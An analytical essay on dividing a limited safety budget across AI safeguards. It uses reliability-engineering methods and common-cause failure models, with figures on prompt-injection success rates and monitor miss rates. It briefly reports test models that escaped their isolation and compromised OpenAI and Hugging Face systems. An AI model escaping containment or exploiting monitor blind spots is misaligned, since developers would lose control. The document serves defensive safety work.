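# Allocating a limited safety budget across correlated AI safeguards

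## Safeguards, budgets and the case for several layers

A safeguard is any measure a developer uses to stop an AI system from causing a given harm. Developers of advanced systems use many at once. They train models to refuse dangerous requests, run automatic checks on what the models do, and disconnect the computers that run them from the internet. These safeguards take money, computing power and the time of a limited number of specialists, and they delay other work. A developer that has set a budget for each of these still has to decide which safeguards to use and how much of each.

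OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives unusually concrete examples of the resources safeguards require. After a security incident that summer, the company stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and rebuilt its research environments at what it called "great cost". Its new monitoring system uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. That computing power could otherwise be used to train the model to behave better, and the engineers rebuilding research environments could otherwise be improving filters.

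How large the safety budget should be is a different question from how to divide it. OpenAI's decision to hold back its largest run was mostly about size, or how much progress to give up for safety. The right size depends on competitors, the law and how bad the harm could be. Dividing the budget means taking its size as given and choosing the set of purchases that leaves the least risk. This is the narrower problem, and it matters even to a developer that spends too little, because a small budget also reduces risk more when it is divided well.

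### Three kinds of safeguard

An alignment measure changes what the model tends to do, chiefly through training. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training shifts the model toward the kind they rated highly. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes the technique as well established but limited by the ratings, which can be inconsistent, incomplete or systematically wrong. An alignment measure misses when the trained model attempts the harm anyway, and its miss rate is the share of occasions on which that happens.

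Some published figures come close to measuring this. Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to attack coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software for a user, with prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a web page or file to hijack the agent. The firm ran each of 72 scenarios ten times. With no added safeguards, the attacks succeeded an average of 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models and 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic paid for this comparison with its rival and has an interest in the result, but the gap does show how much two trained models can differ in their resistance to the same threat.

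Constraint measures, such as permissions, rules, filters and monitors, limit or check what a model does while it runs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to need its user's approval for each command. In its "auto mode", a second model, called a classifier, decides whether to allow or block each proposed action. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to argue for a bad decision. A quick first check leans toward blocking, and a slower second check reasons about whatever the first one flagged.

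A constraint measure's miss rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the auto mode classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary commands. Lowering one rate tends to raise the other. The classifier's quick first check, used alone, missed only 6.6% of the dangerous actions but blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. A miss rate therefore means little without the false alarm rate, since a filter that blocked every action would have a miss rate of zero.

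A containment measure limits how far the effects of an action can reach. For example, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline environments for training and testing the company's strongest models. A model in such an environment may try to attack an outside website, but it has no working connection to the site. Containment misses when the effects get past the boundary. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recounts a prominent miss, in which models in an internal cybersecurity test circumvented the controls that were supposed to isolate them. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, as well as systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. The testers had reduced the models' other safeguards to see their full ability, so preventing harm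 presumably depended more on containment than usual. A miss rate can't be calculated from this incident alone, because that would also require a count of the attempts that the controls stopped.

The three kinds overlap a little. For example, a rule that denies a model permission to use the network is a constraint, and a computer with no network connection is containment, but both block the same harm. OpenAI uses nearly the same scheme, sorting its safeguards into monitoring, alignment and security measures, but its security measures cover both what a system can access and what it can affect. Separating the three kinds is still useful for budgeting because they need different staff, slow down different work and, one hopes, fail for different reasons.

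### Defense in depth and the multiplication rule

No known safeguard has a miss rate of zero, which is the simplest reason to buy more than one. Defense in depth is the practice of placing several protections between a hazard and the harm it could do, so that the harm occurs only if all of them fail. Each protection is called a layer, and the layers used against one threat form a stack. This works only if the layers protect against the same harm. A filter for questions about biological weapons, for example, adds nothing to a stack that guards against stolen passwords.

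The usual picture of layered safeguards comes from James Reason, a psychologist who studied accidents. He drew each barrier as a slice of Swiss cheese whose holes are its weaknesses. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, which discusses the model's use in hospitals, explains that the holes open and close at random and that a hazard reaches the patient when they all happen to line up. Bengio and colleagues redraw the slices for AI as, in order, training, filters in the finished product, monitoring after release, and society's ability to absorb and recover from harm. Developers have adopted the idea too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out the company's safeguards under the heading "Defense in depth across the model lifecycle".

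What a stack achieves is its joint miss rate, the share of harmful cases that every layer fails to stop. For two layers the exact formula is

joint miss rate = (miss rate of layer 1) × (miss rate of layer 2 on the cases that layer 1 missed).

In the Trajectory Labs tests, for example, attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 19.03% of the time when it ran unguarded and 5.83% when an automatic reviewer checked its actions. Dividing the second figure by the first suggests that the reviewer let through about 31% of the attacks that got past the model. This is a rough estimate because the two figures come from separate runs. The 31% is the figure that matters for the stack, and testing the reviewer on other harmful actions could easily have given a different one.

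Usually nobody has measured the second factor. Developers test each safeguard by itself, and to combine the results they need an assumption. The convenient one is independence: that a miss by one layer gives no information about whether the next will miss. The second factor then equals the ordinary miss rate of layer 2, and the formula extends to any number of layers:

joint miss rate = m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ,

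where each m is the miss rate of one layer. This is the multiplication rule, and most of the appeal of defense in depth rests on it.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much using several layers of safeguards could reduce risk. They compare a single safety technique that fails one time in a hundred with ten techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the ten fail independently, all of them fail together one time in ten billion. But if their failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together one time in ten, and nine of the layers add nothing.

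Suppose the single good technique costs the same as the ten mediocre ones together. If the ten fail independently, they are a hundred million times safer than the single technique, but if their failures are perfectly correlated, they are ten times more dangerous. A developer who knows only the miss rates and prices therefore cannot tell which purchase is better.

Real safeguards lie somewhere between the extremes, and Anthropic has published enough data to show where one pair falls. In a study of auto mode, 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary approval requests, and the company ran its classifier on the same commands. The testers approved 910 of them, a miss rate of 86%, and the classifier missed 116, or 11%. Anthropic reports that the testers blocked only 6 of the commands that the classifier allowed, so both missed 110. The joint miss rate was therefore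 10.4%, compared with the 9.5% given by the multiplication rule. If the two had been independent, the testers would have been expected to catch about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses, but they caught 6. A developer who added this already weak layer of human review to the classifier would have gained well under half of the extra protection expected under independence.

People disagree about whether to spread a safety budget over many layers. The blogger OscarD (2025), in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, complains of only ever hearing defense in depth praised, and treats it as a choice between a few strong layers and many weaker ones. A commenter, zeshen, objected that safety engineers don't see it as a trade-off. They add a second barrier because even a great barrier sometimes fails, and this doesn't justify making the first one weaker. OscarD answered that limited resources force the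 choice regardless. This seems right for a fixed budget, since whatever pays for the tenth layer comes out of the other nine. The objection is still a useful warning, because a long list of layers can hide the fact that none of them is any good.

### What the simple arithmetic assumes

The first of the three assumptions behind the ten-layer calculation, that the layers fail independently, affects the answer most. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of the conditions under which they fail. They infer that research money should often go to a technique that fails in different circumstances from the rest, even if it fails more often.

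The calculation also assumes that returns do not shrink. Each new layer divides the remaining risk by ten, and the tenth costs no more than the first. The absolute gains do get smaller, since the first layer cuts the risk from 100% to 10% and the second from 10% to 1%, but the proportion stays the same. In practice, returns usually shrink because developers tend to buy the cheap and effective improvements first, and what remains is harder. Anthropic tried to reduce its classifier's 17% miss rate by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but reports finding no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. When returns shrink within each safeguard, a developer has a reason besides redundancy to spread money across several of them.

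Finally, using the formula requires knowing the miss rates. The 17% comes from 52 cases, and a standard 95% confidence interval on a sample of that size runs from about 9% to 30%. The rate also depends on the test. The same classifier missed only 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data, so a developer worried about theft would put a much lower number into the formula than one worried about overeager agents. Alignment is even harder to measure. In *How we measure alignment* (2026), OpenAI lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and deliberate searches for bad behavior, and concedes that each falls short somewhere. Bengio and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to models and products changing faster than anyone can test their safeguards under realistic conditions.

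### The engineering precedent

Engineers faced a similar choice long before AI developers did. Reliability engineering is the study of how often equipment fails and how to make it fail less. It took shape in the 1950s, largely around military electronics, whose vacuum tubes burned out too often for the systems that depended on them. A designer could pay for better parts or add spare ones, within limits on cost and weight. Choosing which spares to buy, and how many, became known as the redundancy allocation problem, and engineers have since developed mathematical methods for solving it. They have also studied what happens when a part and its backup fail from the same cause.

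The method applies to AI safeguards only by analogy, and no published work appears to have applied all of it to them. The analogy could break down in at least two ways. Two pumps of the same make will often wear out at different times, so the second is worth having, but two copies of the same classifier will mostly give the same result for the same command. A filter against human attackers also faces opponents who study it for weaknesses, which a pump does not. Later sections test the analogy on these points, starting with the case where it works best, a stack whose layers fail independently.

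## Choosing layers when their failures are independent

The redundancy allocation problem is deciding which parts of a system should get spare components, and how many, on a limited budget. A radar station, for example, might need a power supply, a transmitter, a receiver and a computer. Engineers call these parts subsystems, and say they are in series because the station goes down if any one of them fails. The designer can protect a subsystem by installing spares next to the original component. The original and its spares are in parallel, which means the subsystem keeps working as long as at least one of them does.

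*The Evolution of System Reliability Optimization* (Coit and Zio, 2018) breaks every problem of this type into decision variables, constraints and an objective. The decision variables are what the designer controls, here the number of components of each type in each subsystem. The constraints are limits on quantities such as cost and weight. The objective is the quantity to maximize or minimize, usually the system's reliability, which is the probability that it works.

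Kettelle (1962), in *Least-Cost Allocations of Reliability Investment*, works through a small case with four subsystems, all of which have to work for the system to work. Their components cost 1.2, 2.3, 3.4 and 4.5 units and work 80%, 70%, 75% and 85% of the time. With one component in each subsystem, the system would work only about 36% of the time. The cheapest way to reach Kettelle's target of 99% is to install five, five, four and three components, for a total of 44.6 units, about four times the cost of the system without spares. The subsystem with the most expensive components gets the fewest, which makes sense because they are also the most reliable.

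The general formula is short. If each component of subsystem 1 fails with probability q₁ and the designer installs n₁ of them, they all fail together with probability q₁^n₁. The system works only if no subsystem fails, so for s subsystems

reliability = (1 − q₁^n₁) × (1 − q₂^n₂) × … × (1 − qₛ^nₛ),

and the total cost, c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + … + cₛnₛ, has to stay within the budget. If a subsystem mixes components of different types, the designer multiplies their individual failure probabilities instead of raising one of them to a power.

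These multiplications assume that failures are independent, as the ten-layer calculation did. Kundu (2020), in *A multi-objective reliability-redundancy allocation problem with active redundancy*, lists independence among the usual assumptions, along with the assumption that a component has only two states, working or failed.

A designer may want the most reliable system that a budget will buy, or the cheapest system that reaches a required reliability. Bien (1973), in the NASA report *Optimum Allocation of Redundancy Among Subsystems Connected in Series*, solves both problems by listing the undominated systems, which are those that no other system matches on both cost and reliability while beating them on one. With the list ordered from cheapest to most expensive, a designer with a budget chooses the last system they can afford, and a designer with a reliability target chooses the first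 system that meets it.

### Safeguards as components

In the AI version of the problem, each route to harm is a subsystem. A coding agent might leak a customer's passwords because of an instruction planted in a web page, or it might wipe a database while trying too hard to finish a task. Either route can cause harm on its own, so the routes are in series. The safeguards on one route are in parallel, because any one of them can stop the harm. A component's failure probability becomes a safeguard's miss rate, and a subsystem's failure probability becomes the joint miss rate of the safeguards on that route.

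Safety engineers have already extended the method from spare parts to safety measures. Reniers and Sorensen (2013), in *Optimal Allocation of Safety and Security Resources*, use it to choose bundles of accident-prevention measures within a fixed budget. *Optimal Allocation of Risk-Reduction Resources in Event Trees* is closer to the AI developer's choice, because it divides resources between making safety measures less likely to fail and reducing the losses when they do. Mancuso, Compare and colleagues (2017), in *Portfolio optimization of safety measures for reducing risks in nuclear systems*, applied a method of this kind to the airlock of a nuclear power plant. They compared it with the common practice of scoring each component by its importance to the system and fixing those with the highest scores. Choosing whole combinations left considerably less risk for the same money, probably because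 the scores describe the current system and change with each purchase.

Routes to harm also differ in how often someone or something tries them, which the engineering formula leaves out. The natural objective for a developer is therefore expected harm, which is the number of attempts times the joint miss rate times the damage per case, summed over all routes. This differs from the engineering formula less than it seems to because, as Kettelle showed, a designer can add failure probabilities instead of multiplying reliabilities when those probabilities are small. If they sum to 0.01, for example, the error is less than 0.0001.

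The weights can matter a lot. Suppose one route gets 1,000 attempts a year and another gets 10, the harms are equally bad, and every layer costs the same and stops nine in ten of the attempts that reach it. On the busy route, the first layer prevents 900 harms, the second 90, and the third 9, which is as many as the first layer on the quiet route prevents. The developer should therefore put two layers on the busy route before putting any on the quiet one. If layers cost more on one route, the developer should tolerate more remaining harm there. Kettelle showed that when spending can vary smoothly, the failure probability left in each subsystem should be exactly proportional to the price of a given percentage reduction there.

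AI safeguards differ from the components in the standard problem in several ways. In the standard problem, each component belongs to one subsystem, so a spare transmitter does nothing for the power supply. Many AI safeguards serve several routes. Training a model to stay within its instructions, for example, might make it less likely to obey a planted instruction and also less likely to wipe a database. Suppose, again with invented figures, that this training costs 3 units and cuts the miss rate tenfold on both routes, while a monitor costs 2 units and does the same for only one. The monitor is the better purchase for a single route, but covering both routes costs 4 units with monitors and 3 with training, so training is cheaper. Looking at each route separately will therefore tend to undervalue broad safeguards, and alignment measures are often the broadest.

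Unlike a second pump, an exact copy of a model-based monitor adds almost nothing, so it makes little sense to optimize the number of copies. It is better to list each distinct safeguard separately and let the developer buy it once or not at all. The list can include two monitors if they differ in a way that gives the second a chance to catch what the first misses.

A safeguard can also be a chain of steps that must all work. For example, a monitor's alarm prevents harm only if someone reads it and stops the agent in time. Todinov (2014), in *Optimal allocation of limited resources among discrete risk-reduction options*, studies systems like this, with parallel branches that each need all of their parts, and proves that improvements do the most good when they go to parts of the same branch. Suppose a developer has two safeguards, each with two steps, and each step works 80% of the time. Each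 safeguard then misses 36% of cases, and both miss about 13%. If the developer can raise two of the four steps to 95%, improving both steps of one safeguard lowers the joint miss rate to 3.5%, while improving one step in each lowers it to only 5.8%. These numbers are invented too, but the example supports improving every step of one safeguard before making partial improvements to all of them.

### A running example

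The rest of this section uses an example with one route, such as an internal coding agent sending secret files to an outside server, and five possible safeguards. The costs and miss rates are invented, and the costs are in arbitrary units. The example assumes that the developer buys each safeguard whole or not at all, and it ignores false alarms.

| Safeguard | Cost | Miss rate | Log-reduction | Log-reduction per unit of cost |
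| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: alignment training | 3 | 0.10 | 1.000 | 0.333 |
| B: model-based monitor | 2 | 0.10 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| C: second model-based monitor | 2 | 0.10 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| D: fixed rule layer | 2 | 0.20 | 0.699 | 0.349 |
| E: containment | 4 | 0.05 | 1.301 | 0.325 |

The log-reduction in the fourth column is the base-10 logarithm of the miss rate, with the minus sign removed. It is the number of factors of ten by which a safeguard reduces the risk. A miss rate of 0.10 gives a log-reduction of 1, and a miss rate of 0.01 would give 2.

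Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so under the multiplication rule, the log-reduction of a stack is the sum of the log-reductions of its layers. Monitor B and containment E together give 1.000 + 1.301 = 2.301, which corresponds to a joint miss rate of 0.005. Minimizing the joint miss rate is therefore the same as maximizing this sum.

Adding log-reductions also gives each safeguard a value that doesn't depend on what the developer has already bought. Monitor B's log-reduction is 1 whether or not A and C are in place, even though it prevents 90% of all harmful cases as the only layer and only 0.9% when added to A and C.

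The task is now to choose items with fixed values and fixed costs so that the total value is as high as possible and the total cost stays within a limit. Mathematicians call this the knapsack problem, after a hiker deciding what to pack in a bag that can carry only so much. In symbols, with x equal to 1 for a safeguard that the developer buys and 0 for one that the developer leaves out,

maximize l₁x₁ + l₂x₂ + … + lₙxₙ, subject to c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ ≤ budget,

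where l is a safeguard's log-reduction and c its cost. The full problem with several subsystems also has a knapsack form, though a more complicated one. Bien credits the conversion to Ghare and Taylor and extends it to subsystems that need more than one working component.

### Ranking by value for money

The obvious approach is to rank the safeguards by log-reduction per unit of cost and buy from the top until nothing else fits. Todinov describes the railway industry as choosing safety measures in much this way, measuring benefit by the expected number of deaths and injuries prevented. In the running example, the order is B and C, then D, A and E. A budget of 4 buys both monitors and leaves a joint miss rate of 0.01, or one harmful case in a hundred. A budget of 6 also buys the rule layer and lowers the rate to 0.002. No other selection achieves a lower miss rate at either budget.

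At a budget of 8, ranking doesn't choose the best set of layers. After buying B, C and D, the developer has 2 units left, but alignment training costs 3 and containment costs 4, so the joint miss rate stays at 0.002. Replacing the rule layer (D) with containment (E) would fit the budget and cut the joint miss rate to 0.0005, a quarter of what ranking achieves, even though containment has the worst ratio of the five layers.

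| Budget | Purchase by ranking | Joint miss rate | Best purchase | Joint miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | B, C | 0.01 | B, C | 0.01 |
| 6 | B, C, D | 0.002 | B, C, D | 0.002 |
| 7 | B, C, D | 0.002 | A, B, C | 0.001 |
| 8 | B, C, D | 0.002 | B, C, E | 0.0005 |
| 9 | A, B, C, D | 0.0002 | A, B, C, D | 0.0002 |
| 10 | A, B, C, D | 0.0002 | B, C, D, E | 0.0001 |

Ranking gives the best answer whenever buying from the top of the list uses up the budget exactly, as it does with budgets of 4, 6 and 9. Every safeguard bought gives at least as much log-reduction per unit of money as any left on the list, so moving money to another safeguard can't increase the total. This argument fails only when money is left over, because a swap can then spend some of it.

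Bien found the same pattern in a larger problem. In an example with four subsystems and two kinds of cost, ten undominated systems had a reliability between 0.90 and 0.95. Repeatedly adding the component with the greatest gain per unit of cost, under different weightings of the two costs, found six of them. Bien considers the missing four a minor problem in practice, because systems with many small components offer closely spaced alternatives. This reasoning does not apply well to AI safeguards, because a developer choosing among a few large, expensive measures is likely to have a sizable part of the budget left over, and so loses more if that money is wasted.

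Todinov warns against the opposite mistake, spending the whole budget just because it is there. In his example, a company has 30 million dollars to spend on four options. Ranking selects two of them, which cost 17 million and prevent 53.9 million in expected losses. Another pair in the same table costs 26 million and prevents 61 million. That is 9 million more in spending to prevent only 7.1 million more in losses, so a company that is free to keep the 9 million should keep it. The paper mistakenly gives 54 million as the most that the full budget can prevent, which would mean that the last 13 million buys almost nothing.

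For an AI developer, the equivalent question is whether leftover money could protect another route. If it could, replacing the rule layer with containment is worthwhile only if it achieves more than spending 2 units there would. This is a good reason to plan for all the important routes together rather than give each team a budget and tell it to spend it all.

### Bellman's step-by-step solution

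Dynamic programming, which Richard Bellman introduced in 1954, solves this problem exactly. According to Coit and Zio, system reliability was among the first problems it was used to solve. The method relies on what Bellman called the principle of optimality: in the best plan, whatever you decide first, your remaining decisions must be the best ones for the situation that follows. If the best stack for 8 units includes containment, the rest of that stack must be the best one that the remaining 4 units can buy. Otherwise you could improve the whole stack by improving the rest of it.

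This lets the developer consider one safeguard at a time. For each possible budget, write down the lowest joint miss rate that is achievable with the safeguards considered so far. When a new safeguard comes up, there are only two options at each budget:

- leave it out, and keep the miss rate already written down for that budget;
- buy it, and multiply its miss rate by the one written down for the budget that remains after paying for it.

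The lower of the two numbers goes into the table. As a formula, for safeguard k with miss rate mₖ and cost cₖ,

best(k, b) = the smaller of best(k − 1, b) and mₖ × best(k − 1, b − cₖ),

where b is the budget and best(0, b) is 1, since with no safeguards every case gets through. The second option applies only if b is at least cₖ. Working with products here gives the same answer as adding log-reductions.

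| Safeguards considered | Budget 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A, B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| A, B, C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| A, B, C, D | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| A, B, C, D, E | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |

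The bottom right entry is an example. Without containment, the best joint miss rate for 8 units is 0.001, using A, B and C. Buying containment leaves 4 units, for which the row above gives a best joint miss rate of 0.01. Multiplying that by containment's miss rate of 0.05 gives 0.0005, which is lower than 0.001, so the best set for 8 units includes containment.

Working backward from the same corner shows which safeguards make up the best stack. The number changed when E joined the list, so E is in the stack and 4 units remain. In the column for 4 units, adding D changed nothing, so D is out. Adding C lowered the number from 0.1 to 0.01, so C is in and 2 units remain. In the column for 2 units, adding B lowered the number from 1 to 0.1, so B is in and no units remain.

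With five safeguards, this is no quicker than checking all 32 possible combinations, but with thirty it is much quicker. Thirty safeguards allow more than a billion combinations, while the table for a budget of 100 units has only 3,000 entries. The table also gives the best combination for every smaller budget, which is useful to a developer who doesn't yet know its budget.

The same principle applies to a system with several subsystems. Bellman's early version allowed one type of component in each subsystem and a single limit on cost. *Dynamic Programming and the Reliability of Multicomponent Devices*, by Bellman and Dreyfus, also chooses among types of component and handles limits on both cost and weight. Kettelle then made the method practical to do by hand. He listed the undominated choices for each subsystem, combined the lists two at a time, and crossed out every combination that another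 dominated. He had used this on large radar, communications and data-processing systems, and reported that problems with up to eight subsystems typically took a few hours.

A developer facing several routes to harm could make such a table for each route and combine them. This works only if each safeguard belongs to a single route. If the same alignment training appears in two tables, its cost will be counted twice. One way to avoid this is to take each possible set of shared safeguards, work out the best way to spend the rest of the budget, and compare the results.

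### How hard the problem gets

Bellman's method is limited by the size of its table, which needs a column for every possible budget. Setting prices to the nearest dollar instead of the nearest million dollars makes the table a million times wider. If specialists' time is limited as well as money, the table needs a column for every combination of the two, and each further constraint multiplies its size again.

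These limits reflect the difficulty of the problem itself. In *On the computational complexity of reliability redundancy allocation in a series system* (1992), Chern proved that some versions of the redundancy allocation problem are NP-hard. Roughly speaking, an algorithm guaranteed to solve every case in a reasonable time would also solve many other problems for which nobody has found such an algorithm. The paper also gives new proofs that certain special cases of the closely related knapsack problem are NP-hard. These results concern the worst cases of large problems, and many practical cases are manageable.

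The standard test for new methods is the Fyffe problem, published more than fifty years ago. It has 14 subsystems, each with three or four types of component to choose from, and it limits both total cost and total weight. *A BAT-based Exact-Solution Algorithm for the Series-Parallel Redundancy Allocation Problem* (Yeh, 2022) gives the full data. In the ninth subsystem, for example, one component has a reliability of 0.97, a cost of 2 and a weight of 8, while another has a reliability of 0.91, a cost of 3 and the same weight. The second is never worth buying, and discarding components like it is an easy way to shrink the problem.

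The same shortcut of discarding inferior options is safe only when the better ones are in unlimited supply, so it would be a mistake in the running example. Alignment training has the same miss rate as a monitor and costs more, but each monitor can be bought only once. After buying both monitors, a developer with 7 units does best to add alignment training.

Later researchers turned the Fyffe problem into 33 variations by keeping the cost limit at 130 and varying the weight limit from 159 to 191. Coit and Zio report that an early method, which combined the cost and weight limits into one, found the best answer for 30 of the 33. If each subsystem can hold up to eight components, there are about 7.6 × 10³³ possible designs before applying the limits. Yeh's algorithm finds the exact answers in 60 seconds, or in 8 seconds if it starts from a good solution found by another method.

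Yeh also writes that the exact answers were unknown until then. This seems to conflict with Coit and Zio, who credit Bulfin and Liu with solving all 33 variations much earlier, using methods that included two exact algorithms. Yeh objects that the older exact methods were unclear about how many components a subsystem could hold, so the claim to be first is probably true only for the version that allows at most eight.

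For larger or more complicated problems, engineers mostly accept designs that are very good but not provably the best. Since the 1990s they have often used genetic algorithms, which keep a population of candidate designs, combine the better ones, and make random changes over many generations. In *A Bi-Objective MDP Design approach to redundancy allocation with dynamic maintenance*, Fairley, Shone and colleagues (2025) found that most of the work they reviewed uses approximate methods. Their own approximate method, for a version of the problem that includes repairs, was orders of magnitude faster than an exact method and missed one of the best designs in only 2 of 42 cases.

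An AI developer is unlikely to need Bellman's table or ranking for a single route. Even 25 candidate safeguards give only about 34 million combinations, which an ordinary computer can check in seconds. Checking every combination also works with any formula for the joint miss rate, including one in which the two monitors tend to miss the same cases. Those methods need each safeguard to multiply the risk by a fixed amount regardless of what else is in the stack, which is true only if the layers fail independently.

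## How shared causes of failure change the choice

The multiplication rule goes wrong when two layers tend to miss the same cases. One monitor might miss a harmful command in a very long script because its model handles long inputs poorly, and a second monitor built on a similar model will probably miss it too. One extra number is enough to correct the rule for two layers. Larger stacks need more information, and engineers and computer scientists have developed several models of shared failures to supply it.

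### The exact formula for two layers

The extra number is the failure correlation, φ (phi), between the two layers' misses on the same cases. It is 0 if a miss by one layer gives no information about the other, positive if they tend to miss the same cases, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses. With miss rates m₁ and m₂,

joint miss rate = m₁m₂ + φ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂)).

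The first term is the multiplication rule, and the second corrects it. The formula is exact because φ is defined as the gap between the true joint rate and m₁m₂, divided by that square root. A developer who has tested both layers on the same cases can read the joint miss rate from the results and doesn't need φ. φ is useful for estimating the joint miss rate of a similar pair that nobody has tested together.

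If both layers have the same miss rate m, the formula implies that the second layer misses a share m + φ(1 − m) of the cases that get past the first. With m at 0.10 and φ at 0.43, that share is 0.487, so the second layer catches about half of what reaches it. It would catch nine tenths if the layers failed independently. Reducing m tenfold, to 0.01, lowers the share only to 0.436 if φ stays at 0.43.

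Small correlations matter more for good layers than for bad ones. Compared with independent layers, a correlation (φ) of 0.11 doubles the joint miss rate of two layers that each miss 10% of cases, while a φ of 0.01 is enough to double it if each layer misses 1%.

A correlation coefficient normally runs up to 1, but φ can reach 1 only if two layers miss exactly the same cases, which is impossible when their miss rates differ. Suppose one layer misses 5% of cases and the other 20%. Even if the better layer's misses all fall among the worse layer's misses, the worse layer still misses another 15% that the better one catches. The joint miss rate is then 5% and φ is only 0.46. In general, if m₁ is the smaller miss rate, the highest possible value is

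φ max = √(m₁(1 − m₂) / (m₂(1 − m₁))).

φ is easy to misread because its maximum depends on the two safeguards' miss rates. In Anthropic's study of auto mode, φ between the testers and the classifier works out at 0.09. With miss rates of 86% and 11%, φ can't exceed 0.14, so the pair was more than halfway from independence to the worst possible overlap, even though 0.09 looks close to independence. Anyone comparing correlations between different pairs of safeguards should look at the miss rates too.

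### Models for more than two components

With three or more layers, knowing φ for every pair isn't enough to calculate how often all of them fail. Nuclear engineers face this problem with groups of pumps, valves and generators. *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff handbook on judging how serious an equipment failure was, sets out the main models.

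The simplest uses a single number. The beta factor, β, is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause shared with the other components in its group. If a component fails with probability q, the model splits this into (1 − β)q for failures of its own and βq for shared ones, and it assumes that a shared cause always takes out the whole group. For n components, the probability that all of them fail is then roughly

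((1 − β)q)ⁿ + βq.

Adding redundant safeguards doesn't reduce the probability that a shared cause disables all of them. Suppose pumps each fail 1% of the time, and 10% of those failures have a shared cause that disables every pump (a beta factor of 0.1). A second pump lowers the probability of total failure from 0.01 to 0.00108, a third lowers it to 0.00100, and further pumps barely reduce it.

A shared cause sometimes disables two pumps but not the third. The multiple-Greek-letter model allows for this by adding a parameter for each additional component. In a group of three, β is the probability that the cause of one component's failure also affects at least one other, and γ (gamma) is the probability that a cause affecting two components also affects the third. The probability that one cause disables all three is βγq, and the probability that it disables only one particular pair is ½β(1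 − γ)q. The factor of ½ is needed because each component belongs to two pairs. Setting γ to 1 gives the beta-factor model.

The alpha-factor model covers the same possibilities but starts from events. The parameter αₖ is the share of all failure events in a group that involve exactly k components, so an analyst can get it by counting. For three components, the probability that all of them fail is approximately

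(α₁q)³ + (3/2)(α₁q)(α₂q) + α₃q.

The terms represent three separate failures, a shared failure of two components plus a separate failure of the third, and a single cause that disables all three. The NRC uses this model in its own plant models because the Greek letters are hard to estimate directly. Analysts usually calculate the alphas and convert them to the Greek letters.

Shock models describe the shared cause itself. In the binomial failure rate model, which the NRC lists among the accepted options, shocks such as floods or power surges occasionally hit the group, and each component then fails independently with the same probability. If a shock is present in a share s of cases and each component fails under it with probability r, the shock disables all n components in a share s × rⁿ of cases. Adding components therefore helps, but less than it would if all failures were independent. Some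 versions add lethal shocks, which disable every component and so behave like the shared failures in the beta-factor model.

According to the NRC, current models assume that every component in a group has the same failure probability. That assumption fits a group of similar monitors much better than a combination of alignment training, a monitor and a network barrier.

### How regulators estimate the parameters

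The NRC gets its values from decades of failure reports. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) counts an event as a common-cause failure (CCF) only if it meets four conditions. At least two components in the same system of the same plant must fail or degrade. They must do so close enough in time to endanger their function. The failures must come from a single cause, through some link that exposes the rest of the group to it. That cause can't be just the failure of other equipment the components depend on.

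Analysts then rate how completely the components failed in each event. If one cause stops three pumps outright, it counts as one triple failure. If it only degrades them, it might count as 0.81 of a single failure, 0.18 of a double and 0.01 of a triple. Adding up the counts for each failure size and dividing by the total number of failure events gives the alphas. *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) gives an example with data from 1995 to 2005. After adjustments for groups of different sizes, pairs had 37.9 double failures among 2,167 failure events, so α₂ is about 0.017.

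Many types of component have too few shared failures for a reliable estimate, so the analysts start from an average over all components and use Bayes' rule to adjust it with data on the specific type. Two analysts review each event and outside experts check the result, but Ma, Atwood and Schroeder acknowledge that identifying and coding the events still depends on engineering judgment.

The industry-wide averages for 1997 to 2015 are about 0.02 for α₂ in a pair of components and about 0.005 for α₃ in a group of three. Both are roughly half the values for 1991 to 2005. For a pair, α₂ has the same role as the beta factor, so about one failure in fifty disables both components.

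These small numbers have a large effect on the result. If three pumps each fail 1% of the time, the multiplication rule gives a one in a million chance that all three fail. With the industry averages, the alpha-factor formula gives about one in 20,000, which is fifty times higher. More than nine tenths of that chance comes from single causes that disable all three pumps.

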